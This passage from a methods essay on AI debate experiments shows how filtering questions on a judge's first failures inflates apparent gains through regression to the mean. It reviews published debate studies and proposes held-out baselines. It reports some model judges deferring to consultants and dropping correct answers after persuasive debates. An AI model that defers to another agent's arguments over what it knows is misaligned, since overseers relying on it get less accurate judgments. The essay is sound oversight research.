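The judge made 53 errors in each of the first two runs, so its accuracy was the same, but the errors were not all the same ones. In the second run it accepted two fewer wrong answers and rejected two more correct ones, so at least 4 verdicts changed. As many as 106 could have changed, if it repeated none of its errors. The judge may therefore have corrected anywhere from 2 to all 53 of its first-run errors in the second run. Across that range, retest accuracy rises from 4% to 100% and ρ falls from 0.95 to −0.37. The true ρ is surely nowhere near −0.37, but it can't be determined from the totals alone.

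With more questions, the total score varies even less between runs, though individual answers may vary just as much. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, put 993 questions about a project-management method to three models, five times under each of three prompts. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was never above 0.583 points. They take this as a sign that the models' weaknesses are stable rather than due to chance, but the totals alone can't show that.

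If answers to different questions vary independently, the variance of accuracy between runs is μ(1−μ)(1−ρ)/N, where N is the number of questions. GPT-5 mini had the largest standard deviation, 0.583 percentage points on 993 questions, when the prompt told it to justify its answers from the official guide. Its average accuracy with that prompt was 92.39%. Solving for ρ gives 1 − (993 × 0.00583²)/(0.9239 × 0.0761), or about 0.52, so the model would get about 44% of its failed questions right on a retest. The same calculation for the steadiest case, Gemini 3 Flash with a plain prompt, gives a ρ above 0.95.

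Five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and GPT-5 mini's figure is compatible with any ρ from 0 to about 0.8. Anyone who has kept the individual answers can estimate ρ much better by counting how many questions the model got wrong in the first run and right in the second.

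## Which comparisons does the filter distort, and which survive it?

Suppose the experimenter now adds debates to the 1,000-question example. The debates raise the judge's probability of success from 0.5 to 0.7 on the guessed questions and from 0.1 to 0.3 on the misleading ones. On the known questions they lower it from 0.95 to 0.85, because they sometimes persuade the judge to abandon an answer it knew.

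The filter kept 400 questions, of which 20 were known, 200 guessed and 180 misleading. After debate the judge should get 17, 140 and 54 of these right, for a total of 211, or 52.75%. Whether this is a good score depends on what the experimenter compares it with.

| Debate on the 400 kept questions, compared with | Accuracy in that comparison | Apparent effect of debate | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
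| The filtering run on the same 400 | 0% | +52.75 points | Baseline selected for failure |
| A fresh no-debate run on the same 400 | 34.25% | +18.5 points | None, for these 400 |
| Consultancy on the same 400 | 50% | +2.75 points | None, for these 400 |
| The no-debate baseline on all 1,000 | 60% | −7.25 points | Easier questions |

The consultancy figure assumes the very trusting judge from the first section, who scores 50% on any set of questions.

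If the experimenter had run debates on all 1,000 questions, the judge would have got 680 right, 8 points above the 60% baseline. The table does not show this gain.

### Debate against the filtering run

Of the 52.75 points, 34.25 would have come from asking the judge again, and the debates account for the other 18.5. The score after debate is a fair estimate of how the judge does on these 400 questions with a debate to read, because the debates played no part in choosing the questions. But the initial 0% is far too low an estimate of how the judge would do on them alone.

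The same comparison would make almost any second look seem useful. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers to 709 four-option mathematics questions, with no new information. Accuracy hardly changed (GPT-4o went from 80.1% to 78.7% and DeepSeek-R1 from 94.8% to 95.3%), and for four of the five models the second pass was statistically no better than answering afresh. The models corrected some wrong answers but also changed some right answers to wrong ones. An experimenter who kept only the first-pass failures would have counted every correction and none of the new mistakes, and would have concluded that reflection works.

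### People who failed an awareness test

Psychologists who study unconscious perception have argued about this mistake for years. In a typical experiment, one test measures whether a hidden stimulus affects people's behaviour, for instance by speeding up their responses, and another measures whether they noticed it. Often many participants did notice it, and researchers commonly drop them and analyse only those who failed the awareness test. If this group still responds faster, the researchers conclude that the stimulus worked unconsciously.

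In *Regressive research*, Shanks (2016) argues that regression to the mean can produce this result without any unconscious process. Some people fail the awareness test through bad luck, and their true awareness is higher than their score.

To show this, Shanks simulated 200 participants. Each participant's performance and awareness scores depended on a single underlying level of knowledge, plus separate random error for each score. The simulation had no separate unconscious knowledge, so someone who knew nothing would be expected to score zero on both tests. Performance scores averaged 101 across all participants and still averaged 64 among those whose awareness score was zero or below. By the usual reasoning, that would count as evidence of unconscious processing.

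Shanks found the same thing in a model where participants report each stimulus as "seen" or "unseen", which is closer to a judge's right-or-wrong answers. In the model, a stimulus sped up responses only when the participant had truly seen it. As Shanks added more random error to the reports, the speed-up also began to appear on trials reported as "unseen".

Shanks also tested the explanation on real data. Forty people had searched for a letter T among Ls, in displays that sometimes repeated. Afterwards they were asked which quarter of the screen had held the T in the repeated displays, so a blind guess was right 25% of the time. In the first half of this test, 14 people scored at chance or below. If they knew nothing, they should have done equally badly in the second half. Nine did better, two did worse and three scored the same, and their average rose by 8 percentage points. Shanks traces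 the problem to researchers using one measurement both to pick the group and to describe it.

The psychologist concludes that people responded to something they weren't aware of. A debate researcher who compares the final score with the filtering run similarly concludes that debate let the judge answer questions it couldn't answer alone. In both cases the performance is real, but the apparent inability may be partly due to bad luck.

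Shanks had used an experiment on unconscious arithmetic as a main example. Some of its researchers argued in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing* (Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin, 2021) that Shanks had overestimated the problem. In *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection*, Rothkirch, Shanks and Hesselmann (2022) accept that the problem is negligible when the awareness test is reliable, but many such tests aren't. They also argue that their critics looked for the bias in the wrong score, because selection distorts the awareness score, which researchers selected on, and leaves the performance score unbiased.

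Their correction applies directly to debate. They estimate the selected group's true average by starting at the average for everyone and moving towards the group's measured average by a fraction equal to the test's reliability. For the judge in the example, the overall average is 60%, the measured average on the selected questions is 0%, and the reliability is the retest correlation of 0.43. Moving 43% of the way from 60 to 0 gives about 34%, the same answer as the retest formula.

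Psychologists still disagree about the practice. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, want researchers to abandon it, partly for other reasons. They were replying to a best-practice paper by 32 researchers that condones it.

### Debate against a fresh run on the same questions

Debate adds 18.5 points over a fresh no-debate run, and this is its real effect on these 400 questions. Luck in the filtering run doesn't distort this comparison, because it affected which questions were kept but neither of the two scores.

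Medical researchers use control groups for the same reason. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, an article on trials of pain treatments, discusses crossover designs, in which each patient receives both the treatment and the control at different times. According to the article, regression to the mean should be similar in both conditions, but a patient who enters the trial during a flare-up may improve more in whichever period comes first. Questions are easier to work with than patients in this respect, because a model judge with no memory of its earlier answers doesn't gradually recover from a bad guess.

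If the judge is deterministic, the fresh run needs a slightly different prompt, because the original would reproduce the 0% accuracy. The judge's input also must not reveal that it contains only questions the judge got wrong, because with two candidate answers, that would give away the right one.

### Debate against consultancy on the same questions

The filter selected the 400 questions without using results from debate or consultancy, so it doesn't favour either procedure. Both scores include the questions the judge first missed by bad luck, and the difference is a fair measure of which procedure works better on this set. Both procedures must cover the same questions, though. Elasky and colleagues, for example, compared formats only on questions for which every format had produced a valid result.

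The comparison doesn't show whether either procedure helps. In the example, consultancy goes from 0% in the filtering run to 50%, and an experimenter might report that both methods produced large gains, with debate's slightly larger. *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials* (Kypri, 2020) criticises a similar inference from a trial of two kinds of counselling on a Swedish alcohol helpline. People tend to seek help when things are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway, so similar improvement in both groups doesn't show that both treatments worked.

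An undistorted comparison on the kept questions can also differ greatly from the comparison on all of them. Debate beats consultancy by 2.75 points on the 400 failures but by 18 points, 68% to 50%, on the full 1,000. Most of this advantage comes from the 600 questions the judge first got right, where the judge scores about 78% after debate and 50% after consultancy. Some evidence suggests that real debates have this kind of advantage. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that, among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, 8.6% of judgments went from right to wrong after debate and 22.9% after consultancy. Keeping only the questions people first got wrong would have removed all of those cases.

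A comparison is distorted whenever it includes the score used to select the questions. If the experimenter had kept only questions the judge got wrong after consultancy, for example, consultancy would start at 0%, and debate could score higher just because the judge answered again.

### Filtered debates against an unfiltered baseline

If an experimenter saves money by running debates only on the 400 questions the judge first got wrong, and then compares the result with the judge's published baseline of 60% on the whole dataset, debate will seem to lower accuracy by 7.25 points.

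The kept questions are harder on average. Without debate, the judge would score 34.25% on them and 60% on the full set, and this gap of 25.75 points is larger than the 18.5 points that debate adds. By the earlier formula, the gap is μρ, the baseline multiplied by the retest correlation. It is therefore largest for accurate, consistent judges, and an experimenter with such a judge could easily mistake a helpful debate for a harmful one.

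Comparing with the full-set baseline makes debate look worse than it is, while comparing with the filtering run makes it look better. These errors don't usefully cancel, because their sizes depend differently on ρ. When ρ is high, the judge repeats most of its failures, so the filtering run is nearly a fair baseline and the full-set baseline is very unfair. When ρ is near zero, the reverse is true.

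### What a fresh baseline leaves out

A fresh baseline removes the 34.25-point rise that comes from retesting alone. The remaining effect is 18.5 points, more than twice the 8 points that debate adds across all 1,000 questions, because of which questions the filter kept.

Let q be the judge's success probability on a question after debate. The average effect of debate on the whole pool is E[q−p]. A question survives the filter with probability 1−p, so, if debate outcomes are independent of the filtering run once the question is given, the effect on the kept questions is:

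effect on failed questions = E[(1−p)(q−p)] / E[1−p]

The filter therefore weights each question by the judge's chance of first getting it wrong. In the example, the weight is 0.9 for a misleading question and 0.05 for a known one, so a misleading question counts 18 times as much. Known questions are also the only ones on which these debates lower the judge's accuracy.

| Questions | Change in right answers, all 1,000 | Change on the 400 kept | Change on the 600 discarded |
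|---|---|---|---|
| Known | −40 | −2 | −38 |
| Guessed | +80 | +40 | +40 |
| Misleading | +40 | +36 | +4 |
| Total | +80 | +74 | +6 |

These changes are relative to a fresh no-debate run, so none of them are due to noise. The filter removed 38 of the 40 lost answers but only 44 of the 120 gained ones.

The result on the kept questions barely depends on how much harm debate does elsewhere. Suppose more misleading debates cut the judge's success probability on known questions to 0.60 instead of 0.85. Accuracy over all 1,000 questions would fall from 60% to 58%, but debate would still beat a fresh baseline by 17.25 points on the kept questions.

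The filter would make even a coin toss look helpful. A coin gets 50% of two-choice questions right, which is 15.75 points better than the judge's fresh answers on the 400 questions the judge first got wrong, but 10 points worse than the judge on the full set. By the previous section's estimates, a coin would also beat all four JudgeBench judges on the questions they missed.

Real debates can make a judge much less accurate. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read debates, when they gave it no instructions about what to believe beforehand. Keeping only the questions the model first got wrong would have hidden that fall.

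In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) had a model classify how pairs of statements in student essays relate to each other, then ran a debate on all 2,407 pairs with a stronger model as judge. The debates corrected 249 answers and introduced 236 new mistakes, a net gain of 13. A filter that kept only the pairs the first model got wrong would have kept all 249 improvements and none of the new mistakes. Some changes in both directions were probably due to noise or differences between the two models, but the filter would have removed the losses whatever their cause.

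### If the hard questions are the ones that matter

A researcher could reply that nobody needs debate for questions the judge already answers well, so the effect on the other questions is the right one to report. Carro and colleagues similarly say that the relevant cases for this kind of research are those outside people's expertise. But they targeted those cases by choosing unfamiliar topics, not by discarding the answers that judges got right.

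The reply has some merit. In the example, the hard questions are the 400 guessed and 200 misleading ones. On those 600, debate raises accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, or 20 points, which is close to the 18.5 points on the failed questions. With a fresh baseline, the filtered result is a reasonable estimate of how much debate helps on hard questions, at least in this example. The filter is still a crude way to find hard questions, because it dropped 220 that the judge happened to get right and kept 20 easy ones that the judge got wrong by accident.

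The filtered effect is enough to support the claim that debate can correct some of a judge's mistakes. To claim that debate would make an overseer more accurate, a researcher also needs to know how debate changes answers that were right at first, unless the overseer can hold debates only on questions like those the filter keeps.

The overseer can't use the experimenter's filter, because the filter requires the answer key. Some earlier studies of self-correction also relied on the key. They had models revise their answers but used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so a model that was already right never had a chance to switch to a wrong answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) repeated the procedure without the key, and accuracy fell for every model on every benchmark tested.

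Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct one. Mistral Large corrected only 17% of its errors, while picking at random from the other three options would have corrected 33%. Its accuracy still rose from 75.0% to 77.6%, because it kept nearly 98% of its right answers. Tao and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of this feedback, especially for weaker models, comes from preventing changes to right answers.

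An overseer without the answer key can select questions by the first model's confidence instead. Baba and Chudziak also tried holding debates only when that confidence was 70% or lower. The resulting 332 debates changed 84 answers for the better and 48 for the worse, a net gain of 36, compared with 13 when every question was debated. They picked the 70% threshold after comparing several on the same test questions, so part of its advantage may be luck. *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025) also starts debates only at low confidence, and with Llama 3.3 70B about 87% of the changed answers on one benchmark were corrections. A researcher who filters this way can reasonably report the effect on the selected questions alone, since an overseer could select the same questions and leave the other answers unchanged.

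A confidence filter would miss questions on which the judge is confidently wrong. If the judge in the example knows when it is guessing, debating only the 400 questions it guesses on brings its overall accuracy to 68%, the same as debating all 1,000, but doesn't improve its accuracy on the 200 misleading ones. Those may be the most important questions for oversight. A filter on failure keeps 180 of them, but it also keeps 200 guesses, so selecting questions by a single failed attempt is a poor way to study confident mistakes.

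## Which debate studies selected questions on failure, and are their results affected?

The best-known debate experiments take their questions mainly from QuALITY-HARD, a collection of questions that hurried readers, not the debate judges, tended to get wrong. Each study then tested its own judges, so the earlier readers' bad luck can't have produced the reported gains. Other studies sort judges by what they believed before the debate. That is closer to selecting on the judges' own mistakes, so how the researchers did the sorting matters more.

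### How readers in a hurry picked the questions

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted questions that a reader could answer only by understanding a long text. They paid writers to compose four-option questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words, and then had five people try to answer each question by skimming. These people read the question and its options, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had 5 seconds to answer without it. Other readers answered with no time limit, and Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority agreed on the answer and most readers called the question clear. They kept 6,737 questions, and the HARD subset is the 3,360 that most of the five timed readers got wrong.

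Luck must have partly determined which questions were selected. As an extreme case, suppose every question were equally difficult and a timed reader had a 50% chance on each. On half of the questions, at least three of the five readers would still answer wrong, which is almost exactly the share Pang and colleagues found. The timed readers would have scored about 31% on that half, while five new timed readers would score 50%.

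Among the real questions, though, the HARD ones are harder on average, even if some are in that group by chance. Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer a sample of the questions with no time limit and took their majority vote, which was right on 89.1% of the HARD questions and 97.0% of the rest. Nobody had used these readers' answers to sort the questions, so luck among the timed readers can't explain the gap.

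The timed readers are a poor baseline for debate judges. Most of them got each HARD question wrong, so almost any judge would seem to improve on them. The comparison would also be unfair because the timed readers chose among four options, while judges in debate experiments choose between two.

### What the studies compared their judges with

In an early test of debate on hard QuALITY questions, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit. Judges could look at the text for a limited time and were shown short extracts from it. In one condition, they also read a human-written argument for each answer, then a counter-argument to each.

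Judges could abstain if they were unsure. Under the scoring scheme that discouraged abstaining more, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant.

In Parrish and colleagues' study, judges who saw no arguments did just as well as judges who saw them, with the same time, answer options and ready-made extracts, so the arguments can't have helped. The arguments would have looked very helpful if the study had instead compared the judges who saw them with Pang and colleagues' timed readers. Regression to the mean would account for only part of that apparent benefit, because the judges also had more time, fewer options and the extracts.

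Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge altogether. They took questions about the science-fiction stories in QuALITY-HARD and kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant (p = 0.04). These judges hadn't taken part in the filtering, and any question that entered the set by chance was no easier for debate than for consultancy.

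This comparison has a weakness unrelated to the filter. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed in between. They reran the analysis with partial controls for this. When they replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4, they also found no significant difference between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

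Khan and colleagues list their conditions for choosing questions in an appendix. They kept a question only if:

- every untimed reader had chosen the right answer;
- fewer than half of the timed readers had;
- all the untimed readers called it answerable and unambiguous;
- the untimed readers' average rating put it above the level of needing only a sentence or two of context;
- the question's writer agreed with the majority about the answer.

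Only the second condition selects on failure, and none of the conditions involves the judges. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges.

Khan and colleagues gave model judges the same questions with and without debate, but gave human judges different ones because people might have remembered the questions. The main human test used 47 questions, and the no-debate baseline was measured later on 24 others. The 28-point gap for human judges was therefore measured across two different sets of questions.

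The two batches passed the same filters, but one could still have been harder by chance. In the most extreme case, every question would be one that either all judges got right or all judges got wrong, and the 480 baseline judgments would contain no more information than 24 judgments. Even then, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 11 points, so the choice of questions alone would be unlikely to produce a 28-point gap. Khan and colleagues had also run several smaller experiments with different questions and slightly different debaters, and human accuracy after debate stayed between 86% and 92%.

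| Study | Judges | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People with brief access to the text | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People without the text | confidence near 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People without the text | confidence near 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models without the text | 48% | 54% | 76% |
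| Khan and colleagues | People without the text | 60%, on other questions | 78% | 88% |

Debate did not come out ahead in every row, as it should have if choosing hard questions were enough to create a gain. The filter may still affect the size of the gains, but the direction isn't obvious. Debaters might have less to add on an easier question, or they might be able to settle it with a single quotation.

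### The expert ceiling has the opposite problem

Michael et al. and Khan et al. both kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. This is a sensible way to remove bad questions, but it also favors questions that readers got right by luck. Taking those readers' recorded accuracy of 100% as the ceiling would therefore overstate how well an expert can do.

Neither study made that mistake. Khan and colleagues gave a model judge the full text, and it scored 92.5%. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% by asking the debaters, who had read the stories, how sure they were that the official answers were right.

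Khan and colleagues took their ceiling for people from Pang and colleagues' figure of 89% for all HARD questions instead of measuring it themselves. They called it a lower bound because their own filter was stricter. New readers probably would do better on the stricter set, and better still with two options instead of four. But the 89% was the majority vote of three readers, which is usually more accurate than one reader. If the three were equally good and made their mistakes independently, each would be right only about 80% of the time. The ceiling for one person could therefore be higher or lower than 89%.

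The choice of ceiling changes how close the judge seems to come to an expert, but not how much debate helped. Khan and colleagues report that, for their model judges, debate closed about 60% of the gap between the no-debate baseline and the ceiling. The same calculation for their human judges gives 97% if the ceiling is 89%, 86% if it is 92.5%, and 70% if it is 100%.

### Experiments that didn't select on failure

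Two studies that didn't use a failure filter had more mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate offered little over answering directly when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues found gains for three of the five model pairings they tried. Carro and colleagues describe debate in that study as helping only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

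The larger gains in the story experiments are more likely due to the hidden text than to the filter, because hiding the text keeps the judge's baseline low on easy and hard questions alike.

Khan and colleagues' own trials suggest the same thing. When GPT-4 debated in front of a weaker judge, Claude 2, with no information hidden, the debates didn't improve the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 wasn't good enough at weighing the arguments.

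None of this isolates the effect of the filter, because the story experiments differ from the others in many ways. Running the same story debates on the easier half of QuALITY would test this effect directly.

### Judges grouped by what they already believed

Two studies report separate results for judges who began with right and wrong views, because people with mistaken beliefs may need debate most. This split reintroduces selection on failure if researchers group judges by their first answer to the same question they score later.

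*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* grouped judges by their answers to an earlier survey instead. The researchers chose 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from a pool of 650. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. The judges later assessed specific claims, such as whether pregnant women are at greater risk of severe illness.

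Before the debates, the mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and the sceptics 62.0%. Because the two groups started so close together, luck in their first answers can't have had much effect. Both groups gained about 7 percentage points after the debates.

Carro and colleagues grouped people by a choice more closely related to the answers they scored. Each person first chose between two general statements, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. This choice put them in the "grounded" or the "erroneous" group. Before and after the debate or consultancy, they answered a specific question on the same topic, such as what US policy on supersonic passenger flights was in the 1970s.

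People's general beliefs matched their first specific answers 67% of the time. This doesn't bias the results if the general belief was settled, because the person would probably give the same specific answer if asked again. But someone who guessed wrongly on the general question may have chosen a specific answer to fit that guess, and might guess differently next time. Part of the erroneous group's improvement would then be regression to the mean.

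The consultancy results provide a rough check for regression to the mean. If the grouping had picked out many unlucky guesses, the erroneous group should also have improved under consultancy, and the grounded group should have got worse.

| Group | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Erroneous | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |

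Under consultancy, both groups fell by two or three points, and neither moved noticeably towards the other. This check is weak, because the groups had only 48 and 32 people and the consultant's arguments could have hidden such a shift, but it shows no sign of a large effect.

Another version of the experiment partly rules out this kind of luck. Some people answered one specific question before the debate and a different one on the same topic afterwards, so they couldn't correct an unlucky guess by answering the same question again. In the erroneous group, accuracy rose from 31% before the debate to 48% after. This 17-point rise was smaller than the 24-point rise in the main version and wasn't statistically significant.

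Carro and colleagues could assign beliefs to their AI judges instead of measuring them. They instructed each model to hold either the right or the wrong general belief, and its first specific answer matched that belief 87% of the time. Because they set the groups before the model answered, the grouping can't have favored answers that were wrong by chance.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 show why it matters how the groups were formed. Under consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the right belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the wrong one. Regression to the mean would also move both scores towards the middle, but selection can't be the cause here. Carro and colleagues think the model was deferring to the consultant. After debate, the scores moved slightly further apart, from 91% to 93% and from 13% to 8%.

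### Uneven starting scores

The main result with human judges in Carro and colleagues' study is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy. The two groups of judges were already 10 points apart before reading any arguments, a gap that could easily arise by chance with 92 people in one group and 80 in the other.

A gap in starting scores can distort a comparison even in a study that didn't select questions on failure. If the debate judges started lower because they happened to guess badly, their score would have risen on a second attempt even without a debate, but not if they started lower because they held more mistaken beliefs.

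Carro and colleagues ran the same kind of debate with two more sets of people, who later discussed the question with others. These people also answered after the debate but before the discussion, so those answers can be combined with the first set's.

| Set of judges | People | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 points |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | +11.0 points |
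| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | +3.8 points |
| All three debate sets | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | +10.2 points |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 points |

The set with the lowest starting score gained the most, as expected if its low start was partly bad luck. The combined gain of about 10 points is inferred from the published counts, but it is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than the headline figure of 16.

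The evidence that debate helped these judges is still good. Across the three sets, 58 people changed from a wrong answer to the right one, and 25 changed from right to wrong. If people had been answering again at random, the two numbers should have been about equal.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. In the main comparison, the debate judges finished 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy judges but gained 18.8 points more, because they started about 10 points lower. The fairer estimate of debate's advantage is 8.9 points if that starting gap was all luck and 18.8 if none of it was, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. The 8.9-point difference has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the final scores alone don't establish that debate did better.

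Carro and colleagues also found that people with low confidence before the debate gained 4 or 5 points more than people with high confidence, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Comparing these groups is less open to the same objection because both contain right and wrong first answers, so random changes within each group should roughly cancel.

### What a failure filter would have done to these results

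None of these seven studies keeps only the answers its own judges first got wrong and then reports the gain from zero as its result. Seven studies are too few to show how common the practice is elsewhere. Two of the seven recorded individual changes in enough detail to calculate what such a filter would have shown.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* includes a table that splits the consultancy sessions by whether the judge's first answer was right, so some rows start at 0% accuracy and others at 100%. For debate, the same split can be calculated from the published scores and the share of answers that changed. The study doesn't report the combined figures below.

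| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before, all sessions | 283 of 448 (63.2%) | 275 of 448 (61.4%) |
| Right after, all sessions | 314 of 448 (70.1%) | 269 of 448 (60.0%) |
| Right after, if first wrong | 74 of 165 (44.8%) | 79 of 173 (45.7%) |
| Right after, if first right | 240 of 283 (84.8%) | 190 of 275 (69.1%) |

If the researchers had kept only the questions that judges first got wrong, both methods would have shown an apparent gain of about 45 points, with consultancy very slightly ahead. Over all the sessions, debate raised accuracy by 7 points and consultancy lowered it by about 1. Debate did better overall only because its judges more often kept answers that were already right.

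The two columns are also hard to compare because the researchers selected judges as well as questions. All 68 judges did consultancies first. The researchers then invited 51 of them back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful, which could have helped them keep their right answers. Their unaided accuracy was only about 2 points higher, so they don't seem to have known much more.

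Parrish and colleagues also selected their judges, keeping the better-scoring half of the 32 in a pilot. Some of those 16 had probably been lucky in the pilot and would score lower later. That doesn't bias the comparison, because the researchers chose the judges before the main experiment and tested the same judges with and without arguments.

The consultancy sessions also hint at how often people change their answers for no good reason. In 90 sessions, the consultant argued for the wrong answer the judge had already chosen and nobody argued for the right one, yet the judge switched to the right answer 18.9% of the time. In another 135 sessions, the consultant supported the judge's right answer, and the judge abandoned it 10.4% of the time.

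Some of these judges may have seen through a bad argument or become suspicious of a good one. If all the changes were noise, they would imply a retest correlation of about 0.7. The consultant's support probably discouraged judges from switching, so the correlation could be lower without a consultant. This inference is rough, but figures for human judges are hard to find.

Debate's benefit is clearer among low-confidence answers. When judges had rated their confidence at 40% or below, consultancy turned 53.6% of their wrong answers right and 40.7% of their right answers wrong, which is close to what guessing again would produce. With debate, the figures were 61.5% and 11.8%. Guessing again can't easily explain so large a gap between the two, so the debates must have helped these judges. A study that kept only the answers judges first got wrong would report just the 53.6% and the 61.5%, and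 debate would look only slightly better than consultancy.

As with Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the questions the judge first got wrong would have hidden a loss for Claude Sonnet 4, another of Carro and colleagues' judges. With no assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 162 of 190 cases before debate and 150 afterwards, a drop of about 6 percentage points. It corrected 5 of its 28 wrong answers and abandoned 17 of its right ones. An experimenter who kept only the 28 failures would have reported that debate raised accuracy from 0% to 18%.

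## How can questions be filtered without building in a gain?

An experimenter can pick questions the judge first got wrong and still measure debate fairly, as long as the baseline doesn't use the same answers that were used to pick the questions. Statisticians call it "double dipping" when someone uses the same data to choose what to measure and then to measure it. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews ways to avoid it. In one of the paper's simulations, an analyst picks the candidate with the highest noisy score and calculates an ordinary 90% confidence interval for that candidate's true value. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time when the candidates didn't really differ, and 88.8% of the time when the differences were large. The failure filter's error is likewise largest when ρ is low and luck largely decides which questions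 fail.

The simplest remedy is to select with one part of the data and measure with another. Ordinary statistical methods then work as usual, even if the analyst made the selection informally. But the data held back must include measurements of whatever was selected. Neufeld and colleagues point out that when each candidate has only one score, the scores held back contain no information about the winner. Similarly, holding back half of the questions would give an experimenter no information about the ones that passed the filter. The experimenter has to ask the judge the same questions more than once, filter on some of the answers, and measure with the rest.

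A correction formula can't replace the extra answers. Some methods in the review reuse the data used for selection, after working out how the scores of selected cases should be distributed. But every question kept after one failure has a score of 0 in the filtering run, so the experimenter can't use those scores to tell questions the judge can't answer from ones it missed by chance. Without new answers, the experimenter would need an estimate of ρ from another source.

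### Held-out filtering

Held-out filtering adds one no-debate run:

1. Ask the judge every question without debate and keep the ones it gets wrong.
2. Ask the judge the kept questions again without debate. This held-out run supplies the baseline.
3. Run a debate on every kept question, whatever the judge answered in the held-out run.
4. Subtract the held-out accuracy from the accuracy after debate.

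In the 1,000-question example, this gives the correct effect of 18.5 points on the 400 kept questions. It requires 400 extra short answers, which is far less work than 400 debates. Luck would typically move the held-out score by about 2 points. If a model judge repeats the run ten times, the average would typically be off by less than 0.7 points.

An easy mistake in the third step is to drop the roughly 137 kept questions that the judge answers correctly in the held-out run, since they may seem not to need a debate. Dropping them repeats the original error, because it uses the held-out run as a second filter. The judge has failed the remaining 263 questions twice, so its held-out accuracy on them is 0%. After debate it would score about 45% on them, and the experimenter would report a gain of 45 points, although the judge would have scored 25.5% on a third attempt without debate.

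Medical researchers have used the same idea since at least 1983, when McDonald, Mazzuca and McCabe proposed taking two measurements before treatment, one to select patients and the other as the baseline for measuring change. They claimed that this removes regression to the mean entirely. Senn (1988), in *How much of the placebo 'effect' is really statistical regression?*, objected that this works only if the selecting measurement is equally correlated with the baseline and with the measurement after treatment. Senn doubted that this could hold for patients followed over time. If a clinic takes its two early readings close together, for example, an unusually bad week may affect both and be over by the time treatment ends.

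A judge can fail Senn's condition too. Let ρ_H be the correlation between the filtering run and the held-out run. Let ρ_D be the correlation between the filtering run and a no-debate run carried out under the debate's conditions, with the same answer order, for instance. If average accuracy is the same in all of these runs, the held-out baseline is too low by:

μ(ρ_H − ρ_D)

The held-out run can give a badly wrong baseline if it uses the same prompt as the filtering run but the debate prompt lists the two answers in the opposite order. Going by Norman and colleagues' figures, Qwen 3 8B would score about 3% in the held-out run and about 52% with the order reversed. The baseline would be 49 points too low, and even an empty debate would seem to raise the score by that much.

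Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends taking the duplicate baseline on a different occasion from the one used for selection, so that the two are less correlated. Under Senn's slightly more specific condition, the held-out run should differ from the filtering run in the same ways as the debate does. The experimenter should therefore reshuffle the answer order each time and do the held-out run in the same period as the debates.

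Even a model judge can answer differently on different days. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, cites a study of model judges in which answers to identical requests, sent a day apart on shared services, had an agreement of only 0.78. Parikh also tested 96 services offering open models through one online marketplace and found one running Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. If an experimenter lets a marketplace choose the provider, the filtering run and the debate could use different models.

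### Swapped halves

Held-out filtering gives each no-debate answer only one job. If the experimenter asks every question at least twice, each answer can both select and measure, provided it never does both for the same list of questions:

1. Collect several no-debate runs on every question and divide them into two halves, X and Y.
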